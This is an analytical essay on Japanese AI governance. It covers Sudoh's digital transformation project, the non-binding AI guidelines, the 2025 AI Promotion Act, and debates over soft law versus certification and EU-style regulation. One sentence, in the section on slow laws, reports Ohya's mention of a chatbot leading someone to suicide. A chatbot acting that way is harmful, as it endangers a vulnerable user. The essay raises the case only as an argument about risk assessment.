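From October 2021 until fiscal 2024, Sudoh led a project at the Tokyo Foundation, a think tank, on digital transformation, which means using digital technology to change how organisations work as well as to speed up what they already do. In *CPS/DXの展開とELSIの在り方* (須藤, 2022), slides from March 2022, he said that Japan was behind other leading countries, partly because its investment in cloud computing was not going well. He listed six obstacles to linking data. Five were nearly unchanged from 2016, and the sixth was the need to process very large datasets faster.

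Sudoh planned to run experiments on data standards, cloud systems, open APIs and "loosely coupled" data, where each organisation keeps its own database and answers requests through a published interface, or open API. A town's welfare office could ask the tax office whether a resident earns less than a certain amount and get back a yes or no, without copying any tax records. Either office could replace its software as long as the interface stayed the same, but both would have to define "income" the same way. Sudoh and Yumiko Kinoshita had written about linking cloud data in this way in 2010. The approach suits his theory of networks, and it exposes less personal information than one central database would.

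Generative AI changed the project's emphasis. In 2022 the project's description included data standardisation, virtual worlds and Web3, a proposed form of the internet in which users control their own data. By February 2024 the description no longer included any of the three. Sudoh now expected AI to be the core of digital transformation, though cloud systems, open APIs and loose coupling remained part of the project. He spoke of a "democratisation" of AI, because people could now use advanced systems in ordinary language instead of code. He also saw a new danger that false information made with AI could draw large numbers of people into harmful conformity.

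The 2024 slides also cover retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The search often relies on a vector database, which represents text, images or sensor readings as lists of numbers so that a program can find items with similar meanings. (Sudoh's heading wrongly links these databases to positional encoding, the method by which a language model keeps track of word order.)

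This weakens part of his 2018 argument, though he didn't say so. An organisation can now get useful answers from many reports in different formats without first converting them to a single format. The other obstacles he listed remain. If two cities define a household differently, a language model can read both sets of records, but the combined total will still be meaningless. The organisation also still needs permission to use the records.

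Sudoh gave Japan's ageing population as a reason to hurry. He cited an OECD projection that by 2060 the country will have about 80 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, and said that digital transformation with AI would then be indispensable. In his 2025 slides on training people, he expected AI to greatly affect university teaching and research. One of his examples was a Google trial in which AI helps teachers to plan lessons and adapt them to each pupil, in line with the education principle. He wanted universities to be an "agora" where representatives of business, government, civil society and workers debate advanced AI.

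### How well the evidence supports him

*The Impact of Digital Transformation on Japanese Social Structure(-2024)*, the Tokyo Foundation's English summary of Sudoh's project, places Japan far behind the United States, China and Britain in generative AI. It also places Japan no higher on AI indices than Germany, France, India, South Korea or Singapore. Rankings like these combine research, investment and use, so they can't show whether incompatible data are the cause of Japan's lag.

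In *日本の産業DX推進に向けた政策提言* (冨島 and 須藤, 2024), also part of the project, Sudoh and a research assistant, Yusuke Tomishima, combined the accounts of 3,105 listed companies with the government's register of firms certified for digital transformation. Among large companies, certified firms had an average net profit of 50.3 billion yen, against 10.9 billion yen for the rest. But certified firms did not increase their sales or their return on equity significantly faster. They concluded that certification could hardly be said to raise profits, and that companies with money to spare are the ones that seek it.

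They also found that companies' own accounts of their progress can be misleading. Information and communications firms rated themselves among the most active, yet relatively few had the certificate. They proposed publishing measurable indicators, helping smaller firms prepare, and raising the limit on tax relief for companies that invest in digital and green projects together.

This is careful work, but it supports Sudoh's diagnosis only indirectly. A certificate shows that a company met the economy ministry's criteria, but is little evidence of whether others can use the company's data.

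The government has moved in the direction Sudoh wanted on public data. His March 2022 slides include a plan to build a government cloud and standardise municipal systems, with the state providing 150.86 billion yen up to fiscal 2025 and covering the whole cost. The funding addresses one reason for municipalities to hold back, which is that converting old records is expensive and most of the benefit goes to others. But funding alone doesn't make ministries share data or agree on definitions, and Sudoh had been complaining about their failure to do so since 2016.

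## Governing AI by non-binding rules

Because the Social Principles carry no penalties, their effect depends on lawmakers and ministries building them into policy, and on companies writing and following their own rules. Many countries and companies were drafting such rules at the same time, so the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI called for a quick international consensus in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The members still wanted governance to combine law with industry-led technical measures, and they expected to revise the principles as the technology changed.

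According to the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021), the government treated the principles as the framework for an AI-Ready Society in its national AI strategy of June 2021, and promised to consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits. The Cabinet Office also revived the Council, which met three times between December 2020 and May 2021 and discussed the future of AI regulation.

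Governance remained a small part of the strategy, however. Tagui Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, counted the sentences about governance in several governments' AI strategies. These sentences made up 2.5% of Japan's 2022 strategy, compared with 24% of Britain's and 65% of a European Union white paper. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Japan put most of its work on governance into separate guidelines.

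### What became of one demand

Under the transparency principle, people should be told when AI is in use. Each later set of rules has made this duty more specific for a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, but the penalty for not telling applicants has hardly changed.

The Conference toward AI Network Society, which Sudoh chaired, published the AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. They contain ten principles for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their business. Under the principle of accountability, for example, a bank that uses AI should publish a policy on its use, but it faces no sanction if it doesn't.

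The economy ministry issued its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles in July 2021 and revised them in January 2022. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2022* (2022) describes them as action targets, with examples to help a company measure the gap between its practice and its goals. The bank might aim to tell every applicant about the model, discover that its online form doesn't mention it, and correct the form. These guidelines were also voluntary. In *AI 規正論* (2023), Fumio Shimpo (新保), a law professor at Keio University, quotes the drafters' admission that companies might have too little incentive to use a non-binding text.

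In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries merged their guidance, including the 2017 draft for developers, into the AI Guidelines for Business. The OECD policy database page *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.1* dates version 1.2 to 31 March 2026. Under these guidelines, the bank should tell the people concerned that it uses AI and for what purpose, but not telling them isn't illegal in itself. The Washington think tank report *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, from CSIS, contrasts this with the EU, where a company can face enforcement for skipping a required process. Japanese authorities generally wait to see whether harm has resulted.

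Companies that sell to the government have a stronger reason to comply. Kyoko Yoshinaga (2025) points out in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that in May 2025 the Digital Agency issued rules that apply the guidelines' principles when ministries buy generative AI. A software supplier that ignores the principles could therefore lose a contract, a risk the bank doesn't face because it sells loans to the public.

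Japan's AI Promotion Act came into full effect in September 2025. Transparency is among its basic principles, but the Act doesn't require a bank that uses an AI model to assess applicants to tell them about it. Companies have a duty to try to use AI productively and to cooperate with government measures. If the bank's model harmed applicants' rights, the government could investigate and give guidance or advice. The bank could ignore the advice, and would face penalties only if it had also broken another law, such as the one on personal information.

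The European rules are much stricter. In *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, Hiroyuki Sanbe (三部, 2023) explained the draft EU law to an association of Japanese internet companies. The draft classed lending decisions as a high-risk use of AI, so a supplier had to keep logs, provide for human oversight and assess the system before selling it. Chatbots had to come with a notice that they were AI. The maximum fine was 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

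### Sudoh's own view of regulation

Sudoh chaired the Conference when it published the 2019 guidelines and its later reports. From 2020 the Conference spent much of its time interviewing companies and publishing their practices as examples for others. For the 2022 report it heard from SoftBank, Panasonic, Mercari and KDDI, among others, reviewed its two sets of guidelines, and held three sessions on the proposed EU law. These reports are the work of a committee and don't show what Sudoh himself thought about regulation.

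Sudoh's own remarks on non-binding rules are brief. According to the minutes of the Council's first session, published by the Cabinet Office (内閣府), he recalled a symposium at which Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, had stressed the importance of building up best practice. Sudoh concluded that people would have to work out the rules while using the technology, and that Japan should do this together with the large American companies. This is close to "agile" governance, in which a government sets goals, watches the results and keeps revising its rules. It also fits what he said that December, when he denied that he or the government was planning legislation.

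Sudoh seems not to have published a fuller argument for soft law or an opinion on whether the AI Promotion Act is strict enough. Others have argued for soft law in detail, and their case depends on four claims.

### Slow laws and sudden accidents

Supporters of soft law say that AI changes faster than parliament can legislate. In CCRC's *法哲学の視点で AIを考える*, a 2024 interview, Takehiro Ohya, the legal philosopher on the Council, explains that amending a Japanese law can easily take ten years. A law written before anyone knows what the technology will look like may therefore, in his account, miss its target and remain uncorrected for years. Guidelines are easier to correct, and the ministries updated the AI Guidelines for Business three times in their first two years.

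But at the Council's first session, Ohya had said that when an unexpected danger appears in a democracy, the public may demand very strict rules, which are then hard to loosen. He gave the aviation rules on drones as an example. He therefore thought a law passed in advance, and mild enough not to scare off developers, could help prevent this. A lawyer standing in for Shinnosuke Fukuoka agreed that early precautions could encourage the use of AI, since companies now face public anger over ethical failings even when they have broken no law.

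The slowness of Japanese lawmaking supports both of Ohya's points. If a bad law takes ten years to repair, that is a reason not to legislate either too early or in a panic.

In Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1] Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives* (2026), Susumu Hirano, who helped to prepare the AI Promotion Act, argues against making strict rules before there is evidence of actual problems. He says that many of the risks of AI are still speculative. He compares the Act to Japan's equal employment opportunity law, which parliament first passed in a weak form and strengthened as society changed.

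Shimpo thinks the choice between rigid laws and voluntary guidelines is a false one. He complains that Japanese writers treat regulation as if it meant prohibition, and that they worry about harm to innovations that don't exist. His alternative borrows from the way governments regulate electrical goods:

1. Parliament would define which AI systems the law covers and require them to meet technical standards.
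2. Experts would write those standards, including one for how a company manages its AI, and could update them without a new law.
3. An assessor would check each system against the standards, a process called conformity assessment.
4. A system that passed would carry a mark, like the PSE mark on Japanese electrical appliances, and companies could not sell a covered system without it.
5. An independent AI commission would supervise the scheme, including public bodies' use of AI, and run the certification itself.

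Shimpo wants a public certifier because of Japan's experience with privacy certification. A private body runs the country's privacy mark, and he blames this for the mark's failure to win mutual recognition with the EU. He also sees difficulties in his own plan. The law on electrical goods doesn't fit AI services, trading partners might call the scheme a trade barrier, and international standards will probably arrive before Japanese ones.

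Ohya says in his interview that a deeper difficulty is that much of the danger of AI depends on how people use it, so an assessor may not foresee it. He mentions reports of a chatbot leading someone to suicide, and worries that assessors would rate similar systems as low-risk. This is a strong objection to relying on certification for general-purpose chatbots, but a weaker one for lending models or medical devices, which have fixed jobs that an assessor can test.

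The speed at which AI changes is a poor argument against a legal duty of disclosure. A law requiring banks to tell applicants that a model scored them would still apply after a bank replaced its model.

### What existing laws cover

The second claim is that Japan already has laws against much of the harm AI can do. Yoshinaga cites laws that require firms trading by high-speed algorithm to register and manage their risks, require large digital platforms to be transparent and fair, and allow highly automated driving only under certain conditions. Hirano adds that enforcing existing laws will reveal gaps and so provide the evidence for new laws.

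Sanbe replied that a law can apply to AI without anyone knowing what it requires. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the victim may have to sue the developer, the seller and the operator to find out who is liable. He also described a Japanese company that supplied face recognition to the British police, and a court then found that the police had used it unlawfully. He suspected, though this is guesswork, that a clear rule would have steered the company towards a legal market. Sanbe noted that American regulators had published explanations of how existing laws apply to AI, and that Japan had hardly begun to discuss the subject.

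Japan's reforms have since created such a gap. By the end of May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules it considered obstacles to digital technology, such as requirements that a person inspect something by eye or be on site. Companies may now use AI for many of these tasks. But as CSIS points out, the reforms don't specify how good the AI has to be, or who is liable if it fails. The country's AI Safety Institute plans to develop methods of conformity assessment, starting with health care and robotics. This would supply part of what Shimpo wants, but not the legal obligation he wants.

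Existing laws also depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Hirano became interested in AI hiring when some of his students failed job interviews conducted by AI. They told him they didn't know why, or that they could do nothing about it. An applicant rejected without explanation has little evidence to take to a lawyer, and one who doesn't know that AI was involved has even less. Enforcement will therefore tend to miss the gaps that Hirano expects it to find.

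### Whether companies comply

The third claim is that Japanese companies follow guidelines without being forced to. Yoshinaga argues that they fear damage to their reputation far more than legal penalties, and that those that ignore a guideline may lose government support or prompt stricter rules. Leading companies also sit on the committees that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result.

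The Conference's 2021 report, which covers presentations by 23 companies, researchers and public bodies, finds that many developers and service providers had drawn on the Social Principles and the ministry's guidelines to write their own AI rules. Some had gone further than the Council asked by having a person confirm the AI's judgments. Companies had also set up ethics committees, checks for bias and contract templates.

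However, the Conference had picked organisations that were making "advanced or ambitious efforts", and it didn't give a figure for "many". The organisations included Sony, NEC, NTT Data and Hitachi, all of which had been represented on the Council. The report shows that willing companies found the principles useful, but not what other Japanese businesses did or whether the companies' rules changed how they treated anyone.

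Critics and supporters of non-binding rules largely agree about who is unlikely to follow them. Shimpo says that voluntary guidelines work for companies that already care about the subject and have the staff and money to act on it, but are just reference material for others. Ichikawa thinks soft law may suit Japan, but accepts that guidelines often don't reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious users will ignore them. Ohya doubts that the American technology giants will follow the guidelines. Hiroaki Kitano had warned the Council of this in 2018, saying that Google and Amazon made their own rules and never mentioned the OECD in discussions with him.

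Yoshinaga concedes that the model rests on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail. Her argument is convincing for large Japanese companies with reputations to protect. But concern for reputation restrains a company only when the public can see what it does, so a company that hides its use of AI is under the least pressure to disclose it.

### Agreement with other countries

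The fourth claim is that countries with different legal systems can agree on principles more easily than on binding rules. Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By October 2025, 58 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process. Ichikawa adds that Japan can't set standards through market power as the United States can, or through regulation as the EU can, so it has more to gain from making different systems work together.

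Sanbe drew the opposite lesson in February 2023. The EU, the United States and Canada were all preparing AI legislation and, he thought, moving in the same direction. He argued that similar laws in Japan would help Japanese companies to export and foreigners to invest in Japan, while relying on soft law would isolate the country. Shimpo feared that the EU's standards would become global standards in practice, and that Japanese companies would then have to follow rules that Japan had done little to shape.

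Sanbe expected the US Congress to pass a major privacy bill that would also have covered AI, but it didn't. By July 2025 the federal government was promising to remove rules that might slow AI down, though individual states such as Illinois have passed laws on particular uses of AI. The EU has also promised to simplify how its AI law is applied.

Shimpo's concern remains more relevant, because any company that sells in Europe has to meet European rules whatever the US government does. Ohya notes that after the EU adopted its data protection law, Japan tightened its own privacy law so that personal data could keep flowing from Europe. He thought the EU's AI law might eventually have the same effect.

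### The position in late 2026

Japan came close to stricter rules in February 2024, when a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill imposing notification and reporting duties on companies with advanced AI systems. Ichikawa believes the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if such systems caused trouble around the world. That summer, after opinion polls found that many people were worried about AI, the Cabinet Office set up a study group on legislation. Hirano, a member of the group, says it preferred to enforce existing laws first. The bill that parliament passed in May 2025 contained no penalties, and some members of parliament criticised its duties as too weak.

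Hirano calls the result "semi-hard law", halfway between guidelines and binding rules. It works as a cycle. A headquarters of all the ministers, led by the prime minister, proposes an AI Basic Plan for the Cabinet to approve. Ministries carry out the plan, study how people use and misuse AI, and revise their policies in response. The plan is now in place. The OECD lists its priorities as wider use of AI, stronger development, better governance and changes in society.

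The Act's power to investigate could matter more than the plan, because it lets the government examine a case before anyone has proved that a company broke the law. In the interview, published in August 2026, Hirano suggests several uses for the power but names no company that the government has investigated. He expects any stricter rules to come as amendments to industry-specific laws, once it's clear that existing laws and guidelines aren't enough. In late 2025 the privacy regulator was considering a looser rule that would let companies share personal data for AI development without consent where the risk was low.

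Yoshinaga thinks that as AI systems become more autonomous, Japan should consider bringing back the principle of controllability from the 2017 draft guidelines.
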